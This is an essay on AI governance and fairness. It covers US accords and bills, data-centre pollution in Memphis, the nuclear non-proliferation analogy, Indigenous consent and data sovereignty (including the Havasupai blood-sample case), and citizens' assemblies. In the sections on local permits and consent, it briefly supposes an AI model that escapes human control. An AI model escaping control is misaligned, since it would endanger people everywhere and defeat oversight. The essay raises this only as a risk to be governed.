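On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Under the accord, the companies would police themselves, with external auditors and an oversight committee, according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, praised the accord for bringing transparency without new legislation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

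The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. It also gives outsiders no procedure for filing a complaint. A Detroit resident who thought an auditor had missed something could write to the company or a newspaper. A promise that AI companies can interpret and abandon as they like offers little reassurance to someone who already believes they conceal dangers.

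SB 315 is stronger because it is law, but ordinary people have little part in enforcing it. Only the attorney general can take a company to court. Members of the public may report a serious incident, but officials are only required to review reports from developers. The public can read a redacted version of each audit, but incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $3 million in less than three hours.

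The AI Civil Rights Act would let victims bring their own lawsuits. They would first have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and their state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case. A court could award damages and lawyers' fees, and a company could not use a contract to force the dispute into arbitration. The right to sue matters most to people who expect officials to ignore them. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they could not help people killed in a catastrophe.

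Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stronger enforcement. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

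Because the penalties are so severe, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. The sponsors' press release defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), also includes AI that only matches human performance across "a broad range" of domains. An official might argue that some existing models already meet this second definition.

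The summary also covers AI capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The press release mentions only overthrowing it. Both phrases describe what a machine could do, and neither makes criticising the government a crime. But the FBI spent years wiretapping and harassing Martin Luther King Jr. and other Black leaders because it considered them subversive. People who remember this may not want a new department to decide what counts as undermining the government.

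Distrust of companies and distrust of the state often go together. In October 2026, a University of Southern California poll asked 2,980 Americans about trust over data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interest and that 59 percent distrusted the national government. At least 30 percent therefore distrusted both.

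Companies and the state may also be working together. In *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Leadership Conference, John C. Yang accuses the immigration enforcement agency ICE and big technology companies of "normalizing mass surveillance". For immigrant families who agree with him, moving a power from a company to the government may make no difference.

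Rules against AI-assisted weapons raise this fear most directly, because they may require someone to monitor how people use AI. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them want to build a biological weapon. A monitoring system that caught 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the rate of wrongful flags were three times as high in a community of one million users, perhaps because the system processed their language less accurately, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

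If a chatbot merely refuses to answer a virology student's question, she loses a few minutes, but if the company sends her name to the police, she may lose much more. After the attacks of September 2001, New York's police secretly catalogued mosques, cafés and student groups in Muslim neighbourhoods. A police commander testified in 2012 that this work had not led to any terrorism investigations in more than six years.

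Some precautions need less information about people. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses before they examine the customer. Inspectors can monitor the few companies that train the largest models without monitoring their users, and the Sanders and Casar proposal would mostly work this way. A law could also forbid officials to use safety records for immigration enforcement or ordinary policing. None of this would satisfy people who expect officials to break the law, but the ban would give them grounds to sue if officials did.

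Communities may also disagree about which level of government to fear. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reports that civil rights advocates worry new federal policies could stop states from regulating discriminatory AI. NewsOne's *Unregulated Artificial Intelligence Technology Hurts Black America More Than It Helps* notes that Black Americans once needed federal law to protect their right to vote from state legislatures, and at other times relied on states when the federal government would not act. It argues that federal law should set "a floor—not a ceiling". Each government could then add protection that the other had refused, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

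### Who bears the costs

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a disused factory in south-west Memphis to train its AI models. The nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and include Boxtown, founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War. Residents already lived near a refinery, a steel mill and a power station. In 2021 they had stopped a proposed oil pipeline after a representative of the developers called their area the "point of least resistance".

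The electricity grid could not supply Colossus fast enough, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed 35 of them from the air. None had an air pollution permit, because xAI and local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one. The center estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

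The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. On 2 July the county health department gave the company a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed against the permit. By then xAI was building a second data centre, with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP sued the company in federal court, alleging that 27 turbines there had no permit.

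It is unclear how much the turbines have harmed people's health. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. City leaders point to the tax revenue, a quarter of which the council set aside for neighbourhoods within five miles. Many residents object as much to how the decision was made as to the pollution. LaTricea Adams, who leads Young, Gifted & Green, said that "community voices were shut out", according to The Fulcrum's *Latino Voters Raise Alarms Over AI Data Centers*.

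In a poll of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 61 percent opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 percent in the spring, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Views of AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same months, so growing fear of AI is unlikely to explain the rise. People who used AI heavily were almost as opposed (60 percent) as people who never used it (64 percent). In the University of Southern California poll, 78 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres.

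Neither set of published results gives figures by race. The Fulcrum reports a poll of Latino voters in which 58 percent opposed data centres near homes and 18 percent supported them. The campaign group Climate Power En Acción commissioned the poll, and the question mentioned higher electricity bills, so neutral wording might have produced less opposition. The group also notes that about a third of built or planned data centres are in communities where at least 40 percent of residents are people of colour. People of colour are about 42 percent of the US population, so this figure alone does not show that companies choose these communities more often than chance would predict.

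Michael Akinwumi's essay, in a collection he wrote with colleagues, compares the placement of data centres to that of the interstate highways, which planners often drove through Black neighbourhoods in the 1950s and 1960s. Land there was cheap, partly because of discrimination, and residents had little political power to object. A company that looks only for cheap land and fast approval could repeat the pattern without considering race.

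Governments have begun to respond. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, a mostly Asian American city near Los Angeles, banned new ones with 86 percent in favour. Chicago's mayor asked the city council in August to halt new construction, though the 39 existing centres will keep running, according to the Chicago Crusader. Indigenous nations have also made demands about projects on or near their land.

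Some campaigners want to use this power against catastrophic risk as well. A column in The Progressive argues that because advanced AI depends on land, permits, electricity and water, the public can refuse to supply them until companies meet safety standards. A federal bill of March 2026 would stop all construction of AI data centres. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quote a call from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists conditions that include government review of AI products, protection for workers, and no increase in household electricity bills.

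Permits give a community leverage. A company that needs approval quickly may agree to cleaner generators, local jobs or public monitoring, because a long dispute can set it back months against its competitors. Residents who would never get a meeting with an AI company's chief executive can speak at a zoning hearing.

Local permits are a poor way to control catastrophic risk, because a company needs approval from only one place. If 20 counties were suitable and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, all 20 would refuse only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). The company would probably end up in the county least able to resist. When xAI expanded from Memphis to Mississippi, it had to move only a few miles to deal with a different regulator.

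Local officials also have the wrong powers and expertise. An air quality board can measure nitrogen oxides but has no way to tell whether a building's computers are training a dangerous model or storing hospital records. A data centre that ran entirely on solar power could pass every environmental test and still produce a model that escaped human control. Permits for new buildings don't affect existing ones, and a finished model can be copied to computers anywhere.

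Illinois cities cannot fill the gap with their own safety rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 prevents them from regulating AI, but the senate's text reserves only the regulation of the most advanced models to the state. Under that text, Chicago could still refuse a data centre, but it could not require the company inside to test its models for bias or deception. A national moratorium would close many of these gaps, though companies could still build abroad.

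### Who wrote it

Different groups wrote these rules. Illinois legislators worked from a template that California and New York had already used, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The shared template makes the rules easier for companies to follow and creates something close to a national standard, but most Americans could not vote for the legislators who set it. Six companies and the White House agreed on the accord. The Chicago Crusader, citing the Washington Post, says the administration took safety experts' recommendations and then sidelined the experts.

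The AI Civil Rights Act has more support from organisations that represent affected communities. The Lawyers' Committee, which has brought civil rights cases since 1963, promotes it, and groups such as Deaf Equality have endorsed it. Their involvement may help explain why the bill lets individuals sue. However, auditors need only describe "any" consultation with affected communities, so a developer could apparently comply without consulting anyone. Sanders and Casar want "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" to advise their new department, and neither their summary nor their press release mentions advice from affected communities.

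Deborah Archer, a law professor at New York University, wants such communities involved from the start. *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) describes a 2025 meeting where she criticised claims of responsible AI when "the people who have the most to lose are excluded". She recommended community advisory boards and money for local groups, since people who must take unpaid time off to comment on a rule are at a disadvantage against a company's lawyers.

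The United Nations has tried to give poorer countries more of a voice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

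The panel summarises research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects once a year. It cannot tell governments what to do, inspect companies or demand documents, and its remit excludes military AI. It presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. It ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

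The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, has unusual influence for its size because its vote in the General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States. But a government's vote may not represent a minority that the same government has abused. The UN gave more countries a say through a Dialogue that can only discuss, which leaves the most important decisions to the companies and countries with the most powerful AI, and they can ignore it.

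### The argument from nuclear non-proliferation

An AI treaty with real power might reduce the technology's dangers but make existing inequality permanent. People who fear this often point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament in good faith. All five still have nuclear weapons. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

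An AI treaty could follow the same course. If it froze AI development at today's level, American and Chinese companies would keep their models, computers and trained staff, while other countries would have to buy access to technology they could no longer build. Former colonies, which once exported raw materials and bought back finished goods, might recognise this position. The Sanders and Casar bill proposes export controls as one way to stop superintelligence abroad, and the United States, which already leads in AI, would administer them.

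The comparison with the nuclear treaty, which let five countries keep the forbidden weapon, fits some proposals better than others. A ban on superintelligence that also stopped American companies would give nobody the right to keep the technology. The charge of a double standard is stronger against a licensing system that let a few companies continue, or against export controls with no equivalent at home. Where a rule blocks useful technology, the charge also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country can do without a bomb more easily than without better medicine or crop forecasts.

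Poorer countries may suffer most if dangerous AI spreads without control. A pandemic made with AI's help would probably kill a larger share of people in poor communities than in rich ones. During Covid-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. A country with few repair specialists would also have more trouble recovering from a cyberattack on its national payment system.

Many countries without nuclear weapons have reached a similar conclusion about their own interests. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and African governments did the same in 1996. They joined these treaties voluntarily, and probably would not have signed if they had thought non-proliferation served only the powerful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though historians disagree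 about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number low.

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and fallout from one of them sickened the people of Rongelap Atoll. The Marshall Islands joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. In 2014 it took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice, arguing that they had failed in their duty to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and in 2016 the court declined to hear them because it found that no legal dispute had existed beforehand. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The treaty offered the Marshall Islands no other way to make powerful countries keep their side of the bargain.

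## Indigenous consent and authority over land and data

The Marshall Islands could take the nuclear powers to court because it is a state. Most Indigenous peoples have no state of their own, so they cannot bring a case at the International Court of Justice or vote at the United Nations. Yet many governed themselves before the countries around them existed, and some signed treaties with those countries that remain in force. Many Indigenous representatives say this history gives their peoples a right to decide about their land and affairs, and that a government cannot satisfy this right by inviting their comments.

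### Why many reject the word "stakeholder"

When a government consults stakeholders, it hears from companies, unions, charities and others with an interest in a matter, then makes the decision itself. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo leader from Chad and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, told Obara (2026) that Indigenous peoples are "decision-makers and rights holders" and that participation means more than consultation. In 2026 the forum, which advises UN bodies, urged the World Health Organization to stop "the conflation of Indigenous Peoples with other groups", according to the International Indian Treaty Council (IITC, 2026).

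The distinction affects how a state planning a data centre responds to a tribal council's objection. The state might file it among forty other submissions, or it might negotiate with the council as it would with a neighbouring government. Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* similarly separates representation from authority. A company could build a model that describes Indigenous cultures very accurately even though Indigenous peoples had almost no say over the information that went into it.

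This claim does not apply to every community that institutions have abused. Black residents of Memphis can demand equal treatment as citizens, but they do not generally claim to be a separate nation. Indigenous nations also do not share one policy. A speaker in Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* points out that each of the hundreds of recognised tribes in the United States could take its own approach to AI.

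### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a people of about 650, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. From the 1960s, diabetes led to amputations and forced many of them to leave the canyon for dialysis. In late 1989 Rex Tilousi, a member of the tribe, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, whether he knew a doctor who could help. Martin approached Therese Markow, a geneticist. Scientists had recently linked a gene variant to diabetes among the Pima, another Indigenous people, and the Havasupai might have carried the variant too.

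The tribal council authorised a diabetes study in May 1990, according to Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. Floranda Uqualla, who recruited donors, told people that giving blood would help them and might lead to a cure. But the consent form gave a broader purpose, to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to the New York Times report reprinted in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). Markow said she had kept the form simple because English was a second language for many Havasupai. She also had a grant for schizophrenia research. The university's ethics board had approved that research, but donors said nobody had clearly told them about it, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*.

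The Havasupai did not have the Pima variant. Kabata writes that the researchers abandoned the diabetes work in 1991 without telling the tribe, but kept the blood and collected more until 1994. Scientists at Arizona State and other universities used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. An investigation later found 23 publications based on the samples, only 8 of them about diabetes.

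The tribe found out by chance in 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, one of the few Havasupai to attend college, to a student's doctoral presentation. Tilousi had given blood herself, and when she asked the student whether he had permission to use it, the presentation stopped.

Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm. One article suggested that the tribe's ancestors had crossed from Asia, which contradicted the Havasupai account of their origin in the canyon. Edmond Tilousi, the tribe's vice-chairman, called that origin "the basis of our sovereign rights", and some members feared the research could threaten their claim to the land. According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, US rules on human research did not apply to samples whose identifying details had been removed. A study that uses such samples can still stigmatise a group if it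 names that group.

The tribe banned the university's employees from its reservation, and in 2004 the tribe and 52 donors sued. A federal judge dismissed the donors' claims about informed consent, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). A state court then ruled against the donors and the tribe for not following Arizona's rules on giving notice of a claim, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The appeals court revived the lawsuit, but the case never went to trial.

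In April 2010 the Arizona Board of Regents, which oversees the university, agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, after already spending $1.7 million fighting them. The regents and the university also apologised and promised scholarships and help finding money for a clinic and a high school, according to the joint statement by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010). A delegation from the tribe sang in Havasupai as an official unlocked the freezer that held the 151 remaining samples.

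Markow maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies and had done "good science". The form's wording partly supports her on schizophrenia, which is a behavioural disorder, but not on ancient migration, which is not a disorder. Moreover, the council had agreed only to research on diabetes. If its permission was necessary, a donor could not extend it by signing a broader form. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent when scientists store samples for later, unrelated studies.

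In British Columbia, a similar dispute led the Nuu-chah-nulth people to set up their own ethics committee, which now controls research on their members and territory. A researcher took 833 vials of their blood in 1985 to study arthritis, then carried the samples to jobs in Utah and Oxford, where other scientists used them for unrelated work. The Nuu-chah-nulth protested and got the samples back in 2004.

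### Free, prior and informed consent, step by step

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would, but it is the main source for the principle of free, prior and informed consent.

The first step is to establish who decides. Under the declaration, the people concerned act through their own representative institutions, so a company cannot choose a friendly member to sign for everyone. This works well where a people has a council that its members accept, but it worked badly in 2010, when scientists published genetic research on four San elders from Namibia, who had agreed on video because they could not read or write. San organisations objected that the scientists should have asked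 the organisations too. But their authority was in doubt, because the San live across several countries, and a later researcher cited by Kabata found that San people in South Africa made such decisions without consulting the San Council.

A government should also seek consent early, before it approves a project and preferably before the company has bought equipment and hired staff, because refusal after that would be very expensive. The people need an explanation, in a language they use, of what the company plans, how long the work will last, who will profit and what could go wrong. They also need advice from someone the company doesn't control.

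Indigenous communities can then agree, agree on conditions or refuse. The decision is free only if nobody has threatened or bribed them, or made a clinic or school depend on the answer. If a company with permission for a small data centre later wants to make it five times larger, it should ask again.

The main dispute over Indigenous consent is whether a refusal is final. Under Articles 10 and 29 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states may not relocate Indigenous peoples or store hazardous materials on their land without consent. Under Articles 19 and 32, which cover laws and development projects, states must consult "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments take this phrase to mean they must seek agreement but may proceed without it. When the United States endorsed the declaration in 2010, it said the principle of consent called for meaningful consultation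 with tribal leaders but "not necessarily the agreement of those leaders".

Many Indigenous representatives argue that a right to consent means little if a refusal can be overridden. In 2009, James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, said he thought article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gave no general veto. But he saw a strong presumption against going ahead without a people's agreement when a proposal would significantly and directly affect their life or territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further in 2007, when it required Suriname to obtain the Saramaka people's consent to large projects with a major impact on their territory.

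Part of the disagreement is about the word "veto". Few rights are absolute, and the declaration allows some limits on those it contains. If only an independent court could override a people's refusal, and only for very strong reasons, they would still have far more than consultation, which is all they have if the ministry that wants the project can override them. Even a court victory may change little. In 2012 the Inter-American Court ruled that Ecuador had violated the rights of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku by letting an oil company explore their land without consulting them. Thirteen years later, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) was still encouraging Ecuador to carry out the ruling and urging it to pass a law on consent.

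### Consent to collect and consent to train

First Nations in Canada have applied the same idea to information through four principles known as OCAP: ownership, control, access and possession. The table applies them to an invented example, a university archive of stories told by a nation's elders.

| Principle | What it covers | In the archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | A nation's relationship to its collective knowledge and data | The stories belong to the nation, even though the university recorded them |
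| Control | Authority over research and information, from planning to use | The nation decides what anyone may do with the recordings |
| Access | The right to reach information about oneself and to manage others' access | Members can hear the recordings wherever they are |
| Possession | Physical control of the data | The nation keeps the files or chooses who keeps them |

Open Canada stresses that OCAP does not represent Inuit or Métis, and First Nations apply it in different ways. The CARE principles are international. CCDI's *Indigenous sovereignty and DEIA in the ecosystem of AI* lists them as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An alliance of Indigenous data experts published them in 2019 in response to the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data that meets the FAIR principles can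 still harm the people it describes. Looters could, for example, use a well-organised public map of a forest to find a sacred site.

Open Canada argues that permission to use information in a health study or an oral history archive does not automatically include permission to train an AI system on it. An elder who recorded a story in 1985 could not have agreed to its use in training a language model, because nobody could have explained that use to her. The model could also reproduce her story for anyone, including people who should not hear it under her nation's customs.

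Consent is also much harder to withdraw after a model has been trained. The Havasupai could take their blood samples out of a freezer, but engineers usually cannot take a recording out of a model, because training uses each recording to make tiny adjustments to billions of numbers. Deleting the recording from the archive leaves the model unchanged. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, but this may cost millions of dollars and does not affect copies of the old model.

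Some scientists think it is impractical to ask donors for consent again for every new use. David Karp, who has studied consent in genetic research, asked in the New York Times whether universities would need "some massive database of people's wishes". Collective authority makes this problem easier to solve. A researcher who had to trace 800 donors, some of them dead, might give up, but a committee like that of the Nuu-chah-nulth could answer for all of them. However, a donor who disagrees with the committee may be overruled.

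### What Indigenous leaders asked for in 2026

The Permanent Forum met in New York from 20 April to 1 May 2026 and discussed both the uses and the drawbacks of AI. A new study by Ibrahim described how AI can help communities detect illegal mining, wildfires and polluted water. Indigenous forestry agents in Brazil's Katukina/Kaxinawá reserve already use AI against deforestation. One of them, Siã Shanenawa, told the environmental news outlet Grist that his people are safer when they can detect invaders. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads a laboratory developing AI for the Sámi of northern Europe, said that Sámi developers wanted to do the work but lacked the money.

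Kate Finn, an Osage citizen who directs the Tallgrass Institute, said the "consistent ask" from Indigenous peoples was for companies to respect their consent before building data centres on their land. Ibrahim went further, telling Obara after attending the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July that consent should apply at every stage, from mining minerals to using AI tools in communities.

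Also in July, the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held a panel on AI. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway welcomed AI as a way to keep Sámi languages accessible, but said data centres and related mining were putting pressure on Sámi territory. The Sámi "need to be at the table", she said, according to a United Nations transcript. A Russian scholar on the panel proposed a complaints procedure for AI that violates Indigenous rights. Australia's representative endorsed free, prior and informed consent, although a government can endorse the principle and still deny that a refusal would bind it.

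Others at the July meeting wanted to stop construction. Rochelle Diver, of the International Indian Treaty Council, sought support for Indigenous-led moratoriums on data centres. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed such moratoriums. In Brazil, the Anacé people have filed a complaint against a $10 billion data centre for TikTok, saying that the authorities violated their right to consultation. Their leader, Roberto Anacé, says the project has also caused conflict between relatives.

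In Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation has chosen to build a data centre. It will own 51 percent of the planned 650-megawatt facility, which would draw on an idle power plant, according to Grist. The Seminole Nation made the opposite decision, but both decisions meet the principle of consent, which requires only that each nation decide for itself.

### Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander views in Australia

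Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University have asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they encounter AI in daily life. Their Indigenous-led project combines an online survey with yarning circles, an Aboriginal form of group conversation in which people share stories and reflect on them together. According to their report, *Relational Futures*, 36 people answered the survey and 22 joined the circles.

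Carlson and Worrell (2026) report in *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* that participants had limited trust in AI and were often willing to refuse it. Participants worried that automation makes welfare and health decisions harder to see and question, and that AI will fill gaps in underfunded services. Carlson and Worrell connect these concerns with Robodebt, the scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Bledsoe (2026) notes in *Been briefed*, a summary of the report, that participants still used AI a great deal but had mixed confidence in it.

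The researchers also showed participants an imaginary "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether such a system could help people reconnect with their culture. Participants bluntly asked whom the Elder would speak for and answer to, questions that more accurate training data would not resolve. Carlson and Worrell explain that communities trust Elders because of their long-standing relationships and obligations, which software cannot have.

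One less wary participant's biggest concern was "that we get left behind", and they wanted Indigenous people to help design AI systems. In *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* (Vaughan and Woolagoodja, 2026), Francis Woolagoodja, a Dambimangari Traditional Owner, argues for using AI with oral cultural knowledge.

With so few participants, the study can show why people distrust AI but not how common those reasons are among nearly a million Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Carlson and Worrell also argue that systems that are safe for the most marginalised people are far more likely to be safe for everyone. That is plausible for welfare software, where the hardest cases reveal the flaws, but less convincing for catastrophic risk, because a model could treat every welfare applicant fairly and still help someone make a biological weapon.

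### Where consent stops working

Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, told the July meeting that data centres affect her people even though Greenland has none. Their energy use adds to climate change, which is melting the ice her community depends on. Greenlanders can refuse a data centre at home, but no company needs their permission to build one in Virginia. An AI catastrophe would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one developer's mistake could endanger people everywhere.

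In the Marshall Islands, the danger from nuclear testing spread beyond the community that was asked for permission. In February 1946, US Commodore Ben Wyatt asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test nuclear weapons there "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". They agreed, expecting to return. Their consent was neither free nor informed, because American forces controlled the islands and nobody explained how long the contamination could last. Even free and informed consent from Bikini would not have covered the people of Rongelap, over 100 kilometres away, who were exposed to fallout in 1954.

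Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem. By the UN's count there are about 5,000 Indigenous peoples. If a developer needed permission from all of them, and each was independently 99.9 percent likely to give it, the chance that all would agree is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. The rule would amount to a ban on dangerous AI, which some people would welcome, but it would also block precautions. An international inspection system would affect everyone too, and a single refusal could stop it. Refusing a safety measure could leave everyone in more danger, unlike refusing a mine, which leaves a people's land as it was.

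The Woodland Cree can agree to the noise, water use and profits of a data centre on their own land, but they have no authority to accept, on behalf of the Sámi or anyone else, the risk that a model trained there escapes control. If one people's permission were enough to accept that risk for everyone, a company could look for the most willing host, as it can with local permits.

Informed consent to AI is difficult even for a people deciding only for itself. A doctor can tell a patient how often an operation has killed people, but nobody has such a figure for AI. A nation that rejected AI completely would lose its benefits and gain little protection, since it would still be exposed to a pandemic engineered with AI elsewhere.

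Early notice is one part of the model that can still be useful. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a mostly European agreement, a country must notify its neighbours before it approves a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across the border. The neighbours can examine the plans and comment, and the country must take their comments into account, but they cannot forbid the project. Governments could similarly require AI companies to announce their largest training runs in advance, and could send the notice to Indigenous governments as well as states.

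Arizona State University and the Havasupai agreed on an independent investigation, which uncovered publications the tribe had not known about. AI governance could also give Indigenous governments similar access to evidence. They could choose their own experts, publicly funded, to examine AI companies' safety tests and incident reports. Because some of the evidence might help a terrorist, the experts would have to keep it confidential and report only their conclusions. Indigenous communities would then hear about the danger from someone who did not work for the company.

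The right to refuse local use applies to AI almost unchanged. An Indigenous nation could keep a model out of its clinics, schools and police force, withhold its data from training, or refuse to host a data centre. These refusals protect it from surveillance, bad decisions and damage to its land, but not from a disaster that begins elsewhere.

No single people has the authority to make the final decision about a global risk for everyone else. Countries would have to decide together, and Indigenous peoples could take part as governments without each having a veto. Anaya read article 19 as requiring consultation when a measure affects Indigenous peoples in ways it does not affect others. On that reading, a general law on testing AI models might not require their separate consent. But if a government wanted tribal land for a closely guarded data centre, the ordinary rules of consent would apply,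 even if the purpose was to prevent a global catastrophe.

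## How participants are chosen and their views combined

Most people in an abused community will never serve on a tribal council or negotiate a treaty, but some could help shape AI rules as members of a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to hear and debate evidence, and ask them for recommendations, which governments can usually reject. More than 1,000 assemblies and similar meetings have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*.

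Organisers can instead invite comments from anyone. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States did this for AI risk, and found that none of them made a particular effort to hear from a diverse public. A lottery can reach people who would never have looked for a government consultation, but they still have to agree to take part, and people who distrust the organisers have the least reason to agree.

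*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* recommends citizens’ assemblies for judgements about values and about how much risk a society will accept. Members could debate whether faster medical progress is worth a small chance of catastrophe, but they could not work out how large that chance is.

### From the invitation to the vote

In November 2025, 40 people met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, for a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses with a questionnaire that also asked whether people could spare four days. 734 people filled it in, and 177 of them volunteered, about 2.5 percent of those invited. Low response is normal, and when organisers of another AI panel invited 16,200 people, just over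 1,000 registered an interest, which the Innovation in Politics Institute considers a large proportion.

The Swiss organisers blame the missing replies on short deadlines and a technical subject that may have put off people who felt they knew too little. Distrust may be another reason, but the organisers cannot tell from the replies they received why other people did not answer. A parent whom the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused of fraud might well throw away an official letter about algorithms. Among the Swiss who replied, 57 percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. The true figure may be lower, because a university sent the letter and people who distrust universities were probably less likely to answer.

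The organisers then drew 40 names in a weighted lottery. They set targets for characteristics such as age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to those targets. People with university-level education made up 44 percent of those who replied and 49 percent of the volunteers, but 37.5 percent of the final group. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement from the other volunteers.

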